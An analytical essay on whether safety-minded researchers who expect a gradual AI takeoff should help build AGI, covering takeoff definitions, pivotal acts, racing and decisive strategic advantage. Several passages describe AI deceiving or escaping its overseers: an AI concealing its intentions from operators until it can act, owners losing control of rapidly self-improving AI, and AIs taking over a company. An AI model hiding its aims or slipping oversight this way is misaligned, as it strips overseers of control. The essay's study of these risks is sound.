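# Why a safety-minded researcher who expects gradual AI takeoff might still help build AGI

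## The question and the terms it depends on

Some of the people who most fear advanced artificial intelligence help to build it. They usually defend this by saying that they plan to create artificial general intelligence (AGI) before someone less careful does, and to make sure that it does what its makers intend. The plan is easiest to defend if the first AGI gives its maker control over what happens next. But many researchers expect AI to improve steadily at several companies that stay close together, in which case the first AGI would appear when rivals have nearly the same thing. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that the first AGI probably could not shut down other projects quickly under these conditions, and would have to use slower means such as hacking into them. If no single developer will be in control when AGI arrives, why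 would someone who fears it help to build it?

The answer depends a good deal on what "gradual" means, and people have used the word for several different things.

### AGI, alignment and the frontier

AGI here means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as capable people, or better. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, uses a similar working definition and lists eight in circulation. Some require AI to match the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Others are based on economic change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, rather than on ability. The choice of definition can change a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation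 of labour, though a newcomer might take the two for synonyms. Both forecasts predate most of the recent progress. Part of the 69-year gap between them reflects the time it takes for a capability to spread from one company to the whole economy.

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, rather than conflicting aims of its own. Some writers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, also want the system's objectives to match human values. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) is discussed in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026). An AI that faithfully serves a tyrant is aligned in the narrower sense but badly misaligned in Russell's. The narrower sense is more useful here because it separates the problem of making the first AGI do what its builder intends from the problem of dealing with everyone else's systems, and the builder would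 face both. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), likewise treats misalignment as one area of risk alongside misuse, mistakes and structural risks.

The fear is mostly of losing control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Misalignment makes loss of control more likely, but experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

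The frontier is the set of most capable AI systems at a given time, together with the companies that build them. Several companies can share it. Sarma and colleagues recount that between 17 November and 11 December 2025, xAI, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a major model, and each model briefly topped the public benchmarks before the next one overtook it. Public rankings leave out systems that companies have built but not released, so they show only roughly who is ahead.

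### What makes a takeoff gradual

Takeoff is the transition from AI that is useful but limited to AI far more capable than people. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff slow if getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes decades or centuries, moderate if it takes months or years, and fast if it takes minutes to days. Some recent models also define takeoff as the time between two levels of capability. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), it starts with a model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain. At full speed, with a company putting half of its computing power into stronger models and 5 percent into safety, this takes 18 months, which is moderate on Bostrom's scale.

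Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different measure in his essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year interval must end before the one-year interval begins, because otherwise almost any growing economy would qualify. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, a catalogue of the competing definitions, includes his companion condition that an eight-year doubling come before a two-year doubling.

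At 3 percent growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. To double in four years it must grow by about 19 percent a year, compounded, and to double in one year by 100 percent. Three invented paths show how the test sorts cases:

| Growth in four successive years | Output after those four years | What follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15%, 22%, 33% | 2.05 times the start | 50%, 75%, then 110% | slow (gradual) |
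| 3%, 5%, 10%, 40% | 1.67 times the start | 110% | fast |
| 3%, 3%, 3%, 3% | 1.13 times the start | 110% | fast |

The middle path fails the test, although people would almost certainly notice a year of 40 percent growth. So a takeoff can count as "fast" on this test and still come with warning.

AI Impacts, a research group, checked this threshold against history by looking for times when world output doubled in some number of years without having first doubled over a span four times as long. It found only two candidate periods, both before 3000 BC. A fast takeoff would therefore break a very old pattern, though estimates of Stone Age output are mostly guesswork.

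AI can progress smoothly and still fail the test. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, another forum post, points out that AI might advance steadily for years while remaining too small a part of the economy to affect the total noticeably. A worked example in a reply to that post shows where the threshold is. Suppose AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is AI output plus human output, and AI output triples every year. Total output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100 to 300 percent of human output, which takes the total from two units to four. Over the previous four years, AI output has climbed from almost nothing to equal human output. With ordinary human growth on top, the economy has already doubled once, so the takeoff narrowly passes. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only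 an eighth of human output. AI has by then added about 12 percent to the economy, so the takeoff counts as fast even though AI output grew just as smoothly.

### Christiano's point and Yudkowsky's reply

Christiano used "slow" to mean that AI would have larger effects earlier, though many readers have taken it to mean "mild" or "far off". He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build and so tends to come first, and that a somewhat worse AGI would have almost as large an impact as AGI itself. Before there is AI that can double output in a year, there should be AI that can raise it by perhaps half, and he guessed that years, not months, would separate the two. The strongest systems would then arrive in a world already in upheaval. On the fast view, as he described it, they would arrive in a world much like that of 2018, except that somebody would be about to gain a decisive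 strategic advantage (a lead large enough to let them impose their will on everyone else).

*“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* argues that a gradual takeoff could well take less calendar time than an abrupt one, because people would use already useful AI to help develop the next AI, whereas in an abrupt takeoff nobody seriously applies AI to AI development until near the end.

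Christiano admitted that nuclear weapons were an exception to the pattern he relied on. He thought the best argument against him was that humans have enormously more power over the world than chimpanzees do, even though their brains are similar. He answered that evolution never selected chimpanzees for the ability to do science, while AI developers select for usefulness at every step, so a slightly weaker AGI should be nothing like a chimpanzee.

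Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI alignment and a longtime defender of the fast view, commented on the essay line by line in September 2021. He first objected to Christiano's description of the fast view as predicting that growth will leap from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without stopping at 30. Yudkowsky did not expect 3,000 percent growth at all. In his main scenario, growth stays near 5 percent until everyone suddenly dies. He also disputed that gradual takeoff means a larger impact "sooner". He replied that the impact comes sooner relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but that the arrival date is not fixed, and that the gradual view usually puts large effects further in the future.

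The complaint reflected a substantive disagreement about how capability turns into output. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would limit AI's economic effect until the world ended. For example, a company might have the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world could end some years before the car was approved for sale. He also denied that 95 percent of a technology brings close to 95 percent of its effect. He expected an AI that could hide most of its intentions from its operators to behave well until it could hide all of them, and then act. He compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, which behaves very differently when each neutron leads to 1.001 further neutrons rather than 0.999.

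In the same exchange, Christiano replied that any system able to transform itself in a day would have had a predecessor, years earlier, that could do it in a month and would have transformed itself first. He thought sudden leaps such as DeepMind's in Go happen when a large laboratory enters a field that individual programmers had worked on, and that they should be rare in an industry that has already spent trillions of dollars.

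Events since then fit Christiano's account of the technology better than his account of the economy. In 2021 he predicted that coding assistants would start out poor and improve gradually, and that programming would become much faster well before any catastrophe. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's figures showing that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of its approved code in January 2025 and over 80 percent in May 2026. They call the progress of the last few years "rapid but largely steady". But world output still grows by only a few percent a year. If AI far beyond human ability arrives within a few years, its weaker predecessors may not have had time to double the economy. The takeoff would then be fast by Christiano's test, even if no company had ever jumped ahead of the others.

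Whether the steadiness lasts is an open question. Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has a rough counterpart in the economics of research. Chan and colleagues describe a quantity called the returns to research effort, r, which measures whether, once AI does all AI research, the growing automated workforce outpaces the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Below 1, progress fades. At 1 it continues at the same rate, and above 1 it accelerates. The estimates they cite, from historical data on three subfields of AI, run from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The absence of other obstacles is a big assumption, since experiments need computing power and a large training run can take three months or more. Because model generations take much longer than neutron generations, which last fractions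 of a second, crossing the threshold would look more like a very steep climb than an explosion, though a year and a half is still much less than four years.

For a decision about whether to build AGI, world output is only a proxy for how powerful the systems just below the strongest already are and who has them. In this report, "gradual takeoff" therefore means a takeoff in which slightly weaker systems transform the world before the strongest arrive, and "fast takeoff" means one in which a single project's system jumps far ahead of everything else in a short time.

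### How soon, how abruptly, and how many developers

These two definitions still combine three things that can vary separately: the date of AGI, how abruptly capability rises around that date, and how many developers are near the frontier at the time. An early date is weak evidence about abruptness. Sarma and colleagues note that even aggressive forecasts of when AGI will arrive may be consistent with a gradual takeoff.

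The economist Robin Hanson's forecast is the clearest example of a takeoff that is fast but not concentrated in a few projects. He expects software copies of human brains to drive growth so fast that world output could double in a matter of months. Yet he rejects the idea that one project, or even a small group of projects, would outstrip the rest of the world, because he thinks of AI as an input to the whole economy, like electricity, rather than an invention that somebody makes on a particular day. If he is right, a company could have the best AI in the world and still control very little. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* nevertheless classifies his position as "slow", with a warning that he does not expect slow growth.

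The argument for being the first to build AGI depends on how many developers there are and how far ahead some are of others. An abrupt takeoff matters to this argument mainly because it is one way a developer could gain a very large lead.

### Three things people call racing

"Racing" is just as loose a term. It can mean trying to be the first to have the strongest system, staying close to the leaders, or speeding up the whole field so that AGI arrives earlier, whoever builds it.

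Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, thinks the heads of the leading companies want to keep pace with each other. On slowing down, he told Tom Reed in an interview that they "only want to do the non-unilateral things". Such a chief executive may not want to be first, and would slow down if the others did. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out a separate argument for speeding up the field, which it associates with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. The argument is that an earlier AGI is more likely to come gradually, and that a year during takeoff is worth more for safety than a year before it, so the world should be willing to give up some time now to gain some later.

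A reason for one of these isn't necessarily a reason for the others, and they can call for opposite actions. A company that wants to be first should keep its methods secret and would be glad to see its rivals stall. If it wanted AGI to come sooner for everybody's sake, it might publish those methods. A company that only needs to stay near the front, because it wants to influence how others behave or to have access to strong models for safety research, could remain six months behind the leader and lose little. Its presence may still push the leader to hurry, which would speed up the field even though the company had no reason to want that.

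## The argument for building AGI first, and what gradual takeoff removes from it

Wanting to be first is the best-documented kind of racing. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he thought, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. A month later he proposed a laboratory with the mission to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". A board of five people would decide how to use it when the right use was not obvious. Both messages are in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, which collects emails released through the lawsuit between the two men and on the company's blog.

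The laboratory opened that December as OpenAI. Its founders wrote in their founding statement, quoted in Fortune (2015), that human-level AI was hard to predict, and that when it came, it would be important to have a leading research institution willing to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. On an "About" page from around 2017, OpenAI gave its mission as "to build safe AGI" and to spread the benefits widely. It added that being at the forefront would let it "influence the conditions under which AGI is created".

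Written out as an argument, the plan looks like this:

1. Someone will build AGI soon, whatever we do.
2. Whoever builds it first can decide what happens next.
3. We are more likely than the others to align it.
4. An aligned AGI in our hands would prevent the catastrophe that others would cause.
5. So we should build it first.

At least some of OpenAI's founders believed that whoever built AGI first could end up in charge. In 2017 Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever warned Musk that the company structure under discussion could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. They told him that OpenAI existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, might create one. But a year earlier, in an answer he drafted for a *Wired*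 fact checker, Brockman had written that many AI agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. If so, it matters much less who builds AGI first.

### The premises in a fast takeoff

The blogger Scott Alexander, summarising the debate in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), writes that in a fast takeoff, whoever had the first AI would completely control the process. A sensible developer could then do everything right without lobbying any government. If a careless company would otherwise build the first AI, it is very valuable for a sensible developer to build it instead.

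A fast takeoff also makes alignment harder. Alexander argues that researchers would have to prepare the theory without trial and error on slightly weaker systems, while conventional wisdom still put transformative AI thirty years away. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that there is no second attempt after the "first critical try", the first time anyone runs a system intelligent enough to kill everybody if it is misaligned. He says he would accept an AGI that did what was needed with less than an even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he thinks current methods are not on course to achieve even that.

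This is a problem for the plan because its third premise is only comparative. A developer with a 2 percent chance of aligning AGI is "more likely than the others" to succeed if the others have a 1 percent chance, but it would still be better off looking for ways to keep everyone, including itself, from building AGI.

Expecting a fast takeoff also affects how open a developer should be. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk an essay criticising OpenAI's plan to publish its work. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a hard, or fast, takeoff in which safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI. In that case, he said, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to AGI, and said the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed.

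### The premises in a gradual takeoff

Whether someone will build AGI anyway depends little on the speed of takeoff. Yudkowsky thinks AGI is hard to prevent because GPUs, the chips that AI runs on, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to as well. The same conditions make a lead hard to keep, so a developer who says that AGI is coming regardless should expect others to build it soon afterward.

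When several companies are close to building AGI, the first to succeed has much less influence over what follows. Alexander expects ordinary political and economic competition to decide the outcome, with "no real locus of control", though he makes an exception for a few big actors such as the American and Chinese governments. A lead of a few months might still matter if AI speeds up AI research enough to widen it.

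Gradual takeoff weakens the premise about alignment less. It lets developers learn what goes wrong by testing systems slightly weaker than the dangerous ones. Careless developers learn from these tests too, so a careful developer's lead in safety might not grow. But Christiano, in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), thinks it will probably be possible to build valuable AI products without solving alignment, in which case commercial pressure won't make anyone solve it. A developer that cares more could then keep its advantage in safety. It would do so by accepting a safety tax, meaning the speed, money or performance that a developer gives up to make its system safe. A developer with a four-month lead would lose it by spending six extra months on safety.

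Gradual takeoff most weakens the premise that an aligned AGI in careful hands would prevent the catastrophe. Making one company's system safe does not by itself make another company's safe. Yudkowsky compares such a system to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. An aligned AGI that writes software and answers questions is not much better at preventing this, unless somebody uses it to change what the other laboratories do.

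Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careless developer's AGI has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe and a careful developer's has a 10 percent chance. If the first AGI determines the outcome, a careful developer that beats a careless one to AGI cuts the risk from 30 percent to 10. Suppose instead that six developers build AGI within a couple of years of each other, that none of them can stop the rest, and that one failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. With six careless developers, the risk is 1 − 0.7⁶, or 88 percent. If a careful developer replaces one of them, it is 1 − 0.9 × 0.7⁵, or 85 percent. The same improvement in one developer's safety removes two-thirds of the risk in the first case and less than a twentieth in the second.

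The calculation treats the failures as independent. If the developers use similar methods, they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the total risk will be lower than 85 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody can contain a misaligned system or stop a careless project, and most of the disagreement is about that assumption.

### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky argues that while only one or a few developers have AGI, they must use it to prevent anyone else from building a dangerous AI. He calls a single action that achieves this a pivotal act. *Pivotal act*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, defines the term more broadly, as any action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later.

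The entry sets a strict standard for what counts as pivotal. It compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck until an ace turns up, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a bad one. Raising the share of red aces from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal. Raising it from 50 to 51 percent would be highly desirable but would not count, and neither would curing cancer. Uploading fifty human researchers and running them at 10,000 times normal speed would count, even though they might still fail to solve alignment, because they would get about 27 years to work on it for each day that passed outside. By this standard, most of what a careful company could do with an early AGI, such as publishing better safety methods, is not pivotal.

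Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He doesn't recommend doing this, but uses it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He also argues that no AI weak enough to be safe could stop every other AGI project. People can't currently do so because those running the other projects don't want to stop and are roughly as capable as anyone trying to stop them. An AI that could overcome this would have to do things that people can't work out how to do themselves, which makes it dangerous if its makers have got the alignment wrong.

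Pivotal acts are also harder in a gradual takeoff if rivals have AI nearly as good as the leader's. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, alignment researcher Seth Herd considers how such an act might go. After sabotaging the existing projects through their software, the first AGI's owners would need elaborate monitoring to prevent new ones. The attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war, and the people in charge might not have the nerve to try. Herd thinks a government would be more likely than a company to go ahead, but that the danger of nuclear escalation would also be greater.

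Herd thinks holding back is also dangerous. More and more people would come to control AGIs capable of recursive self-improvement, which means the AGIs could do a growing share of the work of building their own successors. Any owner could order an AGI to hide, build self-replicating factories, improve itself and develop weapons until it had one that would work. Herd compares this to a prisoner's dilemma with many players and only one round. Everyone would be better off if they all held back, but the first to attack probably wins, and nobody can punish the attacker in a later round. He expects the worst people to attack first, because decent people are more reluctant to risk mass destruction. So a careful developer might solve alignment, behave well and still lose to somebody who used an equally obedient AGI to attack.

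A commenter on the essay objected that Herd could not claim both that the first attack wins and that a pivotal act is too hard. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act is feasible, since it would be the first attack. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker cannot stop others from building new AGIs either. Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody, and that people might put it off until it was bloodier still. I see no contradiction if the two claims concern different times, since early AGIs might be too weak to stop the other projects cleanly, while later ones are strong enough to win a war. But his argument needs attack to be easier than defence at that later stage, and he gives little support for this.

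He changed part of his forecast after two days of discussion. He now thought the first groups to control AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act before AGIs capable of full self-improvement became widespread, even if doing so was risky. He also thought humanity could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligent systems under a few governments, much as it has survived with nine nuclear powers. He mainly hoped that the first people to talk with a superhuman AGI would see the danger, declare a global moratorium and share the benefits widely enough to win other governments' support.

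Planning a pivotal act may do harm long before anyone has the AGI to carry it out. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, reported in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) that he knew a number of people who thought the only or best way to reduce the risk was for a team with aligned AGI to shut down all other AGI projects by force. His follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), argued that a laboratory known to have such plans would frighten its rivals into trying to build AGI first. The laboratory would also have to hire people willing to break laws and invade other companies' property, and its chief executive would have to wonder whether one of them might leave with the AGI on a thumb drive. Christiano also argues that a company powerful enough to restrict everybody's computers could dictate a new world order, so states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence.

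Critch prefers to reach the same outcome through many institutions. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of devices can disable machines that appear to be running rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build and install part of it. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would operate the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. He said the proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. He was right about the example, since such a system would need a good deal of coercion. But Critch's criticism of the single laboratory's plan still holds, because rivals can react to that plan years before anyone carries it out.

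### The deployment problem

Christiano thinks the search for one decisive act is misguided. Aligned AI could reduce the danger in many smaller ways. It could advance alignment research, demonstrate convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous, and use up what he calls the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise use to grow explosively. For example, if aligned AI finds and fixes a security hole, a misaligned AI that arrives later can't exploit it.

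Holden Karnofsky, who cofounded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, developed this view more fully. *Racing through a minefield* (Karnofsky 2022) compares AI developers to racers crossing a minefield in which a single mine can endanger them all. A developer that goes too fast may set one off, but if it goes too slowly, someone less cautious may get ahead and set one off instead. In 2023 Karnofsky divided the task into two phases. The initial alignment problem is to build the first AI systems that are both safe and very powerful, at roughly human level. The deployment problem is to keep others from deploying dangerous AI even after someone knows how to build it safely. It also includes keeping AI aligned as it goes beyond human level.

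The argument for building AGI first conflates two phases, initial alignment and deployment. A developer that builds and aligns AGI has solved the initial alignment problem for itself. It might be able to handle deployment alone in a fast takeoff, but in a gradual one, all other developers still have to solve the same problem or be stopped.

Karnofsky hopes that cautious developers and governments will team up until they outnumber the incautious ones and can stop misaligned systems from being deployed, or limit the damage if they are. Better alignment methods would reduce the safety tax, so that even developers who care little about the danger might build safe systems. Demonstrations of the danger could change the minds of others. Companies could agree on safety standards that governments later adopt and enforce. Widely used safe AI systems would also hinder misaligned ones by competing with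 them for money and allies.

Containment can reduce the total risk more than any one developer's success at alignment. In the example of six developers above, suppose that the others could contain nine out of ten failures. The risk from each careless developer's AGI would fall from 30 percent to 3 percent, the careful developer's from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the total from 85 percent to about 15 percent. Making all six developers careful, with no containment, would reduce the total only to 47 percent. The nine-in-ten rate is invented, like the other figures, and the benefit depends on whether anything like it is achievable.

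Karnofsky concedes that it may not be. Attack might be so much easier than defence that a few misaligned systems cause a catastrophe even when aligned ones greatly outnumber them, which is close to Herd's fear. Karnofsky finds this plausible but does not think it should be the default assumption. He also accepts that AI may go from roughly human level to far beyond it in only months, though he thinks AI systems could do a lot of safety work in that time. He would be nervous even if safe AI took only 10 percent more effort than dangerous AI, because so many developers could decide not to make the extra effort.

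Developers' resources matter as well as their number. One careless company with half of the world's AI chips would matter more than five careful companies that shared a tenth of them. Developers also have to judge who is careful, including themselves. Karnofsky warns that people are easily biased towards thinking that their own systems are safer than other people's and that they should therefore go ahead. This bias would affect the plan to build AGI first just as badly, since every developer that adopts the plan has to believe that it is more likely than others to get alignment right.

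Spreading the work over many institutions doesn't remove the need for force either. Karnofsky expects that governments might use sanctions, cyberwarfare or even military attacks to stop dangerous projects abroad. A government that breaks into another country's AI project is doing much the same thing as a company that does so. The government at least has some legal authority and experience in dealing with other states, but the risk of escalation that worries Herd remains.

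### Winning, or shaping what others do

Alexander concludes from his account of who would be in control that the slower the takeoff someone expects, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should work on steering governments and companies. But this is not yet a reason to build frontier models, because people can try to influence governments from a university or a campaign group.

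In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it had to be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities to be effective, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It gave no evidence for this claim, which marks a change from the 2015 plan. OpenAI still meant to try to build AGI, but it would now consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build safe AGI. It also promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project with similar values that came close to building AGI before it did. It would not have promised this if it thought everything depended on being first. Karnofsky adds that if all careful developers stay out, incautious ones will probably end up with the more powerful AI.

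That leaves two possible motives for a careful developer in a gradual takeoff. One is still to win the race. *Want to win the AGI race?*, written from the point of view of someone who fears Chinese dominance, argues that if China gets AGI first, the rapid progress that follows could give it a decisive advantage, so anyone who wants to beat China should invest in alignment. In a gradual takeoff, this motive holds only if whoever is ahead can turn a modest lead into a decisive one. The physicist Max Tegmark objects in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) that if the West races, China will almost certainly race too, and both will cut corners on safety. He calls the result a suicide race, where the winner ends up no better off than the loser, unlike in an arms race.

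The other motive is to shape what other developers and governments do. A developer can do this from second or third place, as long as its presence changes their behaviour. Irving told Reed that an agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough to slow AI down, counting the heads of the laboratories, the leaders of a couple of countries and possibly some people in China. A careful developer could do a lot by helping to arrange such a deal if Irving is right that the heads of the laboratories would slow down together. But Karnofsky, who has since joined Anthropic, strongly rejected the idea that everyone wishes they could slow down but feels forced to race, in a July 2025 conversation with Robert Wiblin. If he is right, many of the developer's rivals would turn the deal down, and it would first have to change what they want or persuade governments to overrule them.

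## Whether a small lead can still decide the outcome

In a gradual takeoff, a careful developer can expect to lead its rivals by a few months at best. Anyone who still wants to win the race has to believe that such a lead can grow into a decisive strategic advantage. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo made a detailed case for this in 2019 and found a serious mistake in it a few months later.

### What makes an advantage decisive

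By Bostrom's definition, quoted in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), an AI or its owner has a decisive strategic advantage if its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The holder need not use that advantage to take over the world. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) thought that a project with an aligned AI might instead help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects.

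Leading a market is far from enough to decide the outcome. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander points out that Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars and founded companies that are still influential. But the overall balance of power didn't change, and Toyota and Tesla now matter just as much. A company could likewise have the most popular AI model without being able to stop others from building one.

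A temporary military edge isn't decisive either. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. The weapons helped it win the Second World War but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own. Rivals can copy a better product and can often rearm after losing a war, but they can't recover from a decisive advantage unless its holder lets them.

### Kokotajlo's argument

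Kokotajlo thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single AI project would be able to gain a decisive advantage, even though he accepted Christiano's forecast of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He was answering people who thought gradual takeoff ruled out such an advantage because there would always be projects only slightly weaker than the leader, and these would form coalitions against it.

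He began with military history. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 would have had about a 90 percent chance of winning a war against the whole world of 1910. He thought a great power 30 years ahead of everybody else could have taken over the world at several points in the last three centuries, but no country got that far ahead because a handful of powers kept up with each other. He reasoned that if technology moves 10 to 100 times as fast, a lead of three years to about four months should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

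The comparison with 1910 overstates the invader's advantage, because a German army of 1939 would soon have needed ammunition and spare parts that the factories of 1910 could not make. A developer whose AI designs weapons that nobody can yet manufacture would have a similar problem.

In Kokotajlo's model, one project can pull ahead even if it makes only a small share of all discoveries. Each project can use every public discovery plus the ones it has kept secret, so the project with the most secrets can use the most discoveries. Because knowing more speeds up research, its stock of secrets also grows faster than anyone else's.

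A small lead can decide the outcome only if the leader's secrets stay secret for a few years. Kokotajlo thought they could, because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as the technology. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology from spreading abroad, but it had to guard a whole economy for decades, whereas an AI company only has to guard itself for a few years. He also didn't expect a need for revenue to force companies to sell their best systems, since DeepMind had never made a profit and was losing its parent company something like a billion dollars a year.

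He imagined the leading companies "going quiet", with the leader a year ahead of the runner-up. Spying and leaks might cut the lead to six months midway through the takeoff. He thought six months then would be like a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution. But his own multiplier converts six months to only 5 to 50 years, and the low end is well short of the 30 years he thought a conqueror would need.

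He doubted that the weaker projects could save themselves by joining forces, because AI research depends so much on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would just be another project that could gain a decisive advantage.

### Ahead in ideas, ahead in months

In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo withdrew the argument. He had assumed that a project with a lead of up to three years had a reasonable chance of keeping it throughout the takeoff. He realized he had confused two measures of a lead: how many secret discoveries the leader has that its rival lacks, and how long the rival will take to reach the leader's present position.

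He compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a highway, one entering three seconds after the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The same happens with the projects if both keep everything secret. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public discoveries, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The lead in distance still grows slightly, but the lead in time shrinks a lot because the second car covers the gap much faster.

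If a developer is four months ahead and AI doubles the pace of research, its lead equals eight months of progress at the old pace. At ten times the pace, it equals forty months. The strongest public model forty months before December 2026 was GPT-4, so a gap of that size could matter a great deal. But a rival that speeds up in the same way will still reach the leader's present position in four months.

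How the lead develops depends on who gets the speed-up, and when. These figures show the position a year after the leader's research becomes ten times as fast:

| Who speeds up tenfold | Lead, in months of progress at the old pace | Time the rival needs to reach the leader's position |
|---|---|---|
| The leader at once, the rival four months later | 40 | 4 months |
| Both at once | 4 | 12 days |
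| Only the leader | 112 | more than 9 years |

If each developer speeds up when its own AI becomes good enough, a four-month lead stays at four months. If the speed-up comes from tools that anyone can buy, both developers get it at once, and the same lead shrinks to less than two weeks. The lead grows to years only if the rival never gets the speed-up. So a company shortens its own lead when it sells its best model as a research assistant.

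A commenter asked Kokotajlo whether the ability to dominate would depend on the lead in ideas rather than calendar time. He replied "maybe" and conceded that his model was rough. If the commenter is right, a leader with forty months' worth of extra progress might win even though its rival is only four months behind. But the leader would have each new ability to itself for only four months, so it would have to use it within that time or keep finding new abilities that matter as much. Once a rival can protect its computers and threaten retaliation, being further ahead may not help.

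Kokotajlo concluded that "a strong automatic force" works against a decisive advantage whenever many projects share in the takeoff. He still thought such an advantage was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaks would not keep pace with the technology. He also thought a company doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a several-year takeoff could probably gain one.

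Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead and win a war, but did not think a company could. Kokotajlo answered that a company with better technology might take over its government through lobbying and activism instead of fighting it. But he usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company, which for a careful developer would be a failure of alignment.

### What the leader would have to do in four months

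To stop careless projects by itself, the leader would have to carry out a pivotal act before any rival caught up. Four months is very little time for this. As Chan and colleagues note, one large training run can take three months or more, so the leader might have time to train only one new generation of its AI.

Faster AI research also does not speed up everything else, such as building factories. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) cites the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones. These have to be manufactured, and robotics has advanced comparatively slowly. The leader might therefore need something that overcomes its rivals' nuclear deterrent, such as a new kind of weapon or much better strategic decisions.

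Software is the more plausible route, because an AI that can break into rivals' data centres, or help its owner win over a government, doesn't have to wait for factories to be built. Karnofsky thinks AI may go from roughly human level to far beyond it in only months. If he is right, a lead of several months could cover most of that transition, and for a while the leader would have vastly superhuman systems while its rivals had roughly human ones. The leader would then face more danger from its own AI, which it would have had very little time to test, than from its rivals.

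Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that even if recursive self-improvement put one project far ahead, as some people expect, such rapid progress would make the project's owner more likely to lose control of the AI. No person or company would then have a decisive advantage, though an AI might.

Rivals can also shorten the lead by stealing the leader's newest model. A rival that does this is behind only by what the leader has built since the theft, plus the time it takes to get the stolen model running. A theft every month would cut a four-month lead to about one month. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where the top level can withstand top-priority operations by well-resourced states. They think a company is very unlikely to be able to reach level 4 or 5 through quick fixes over a few months.

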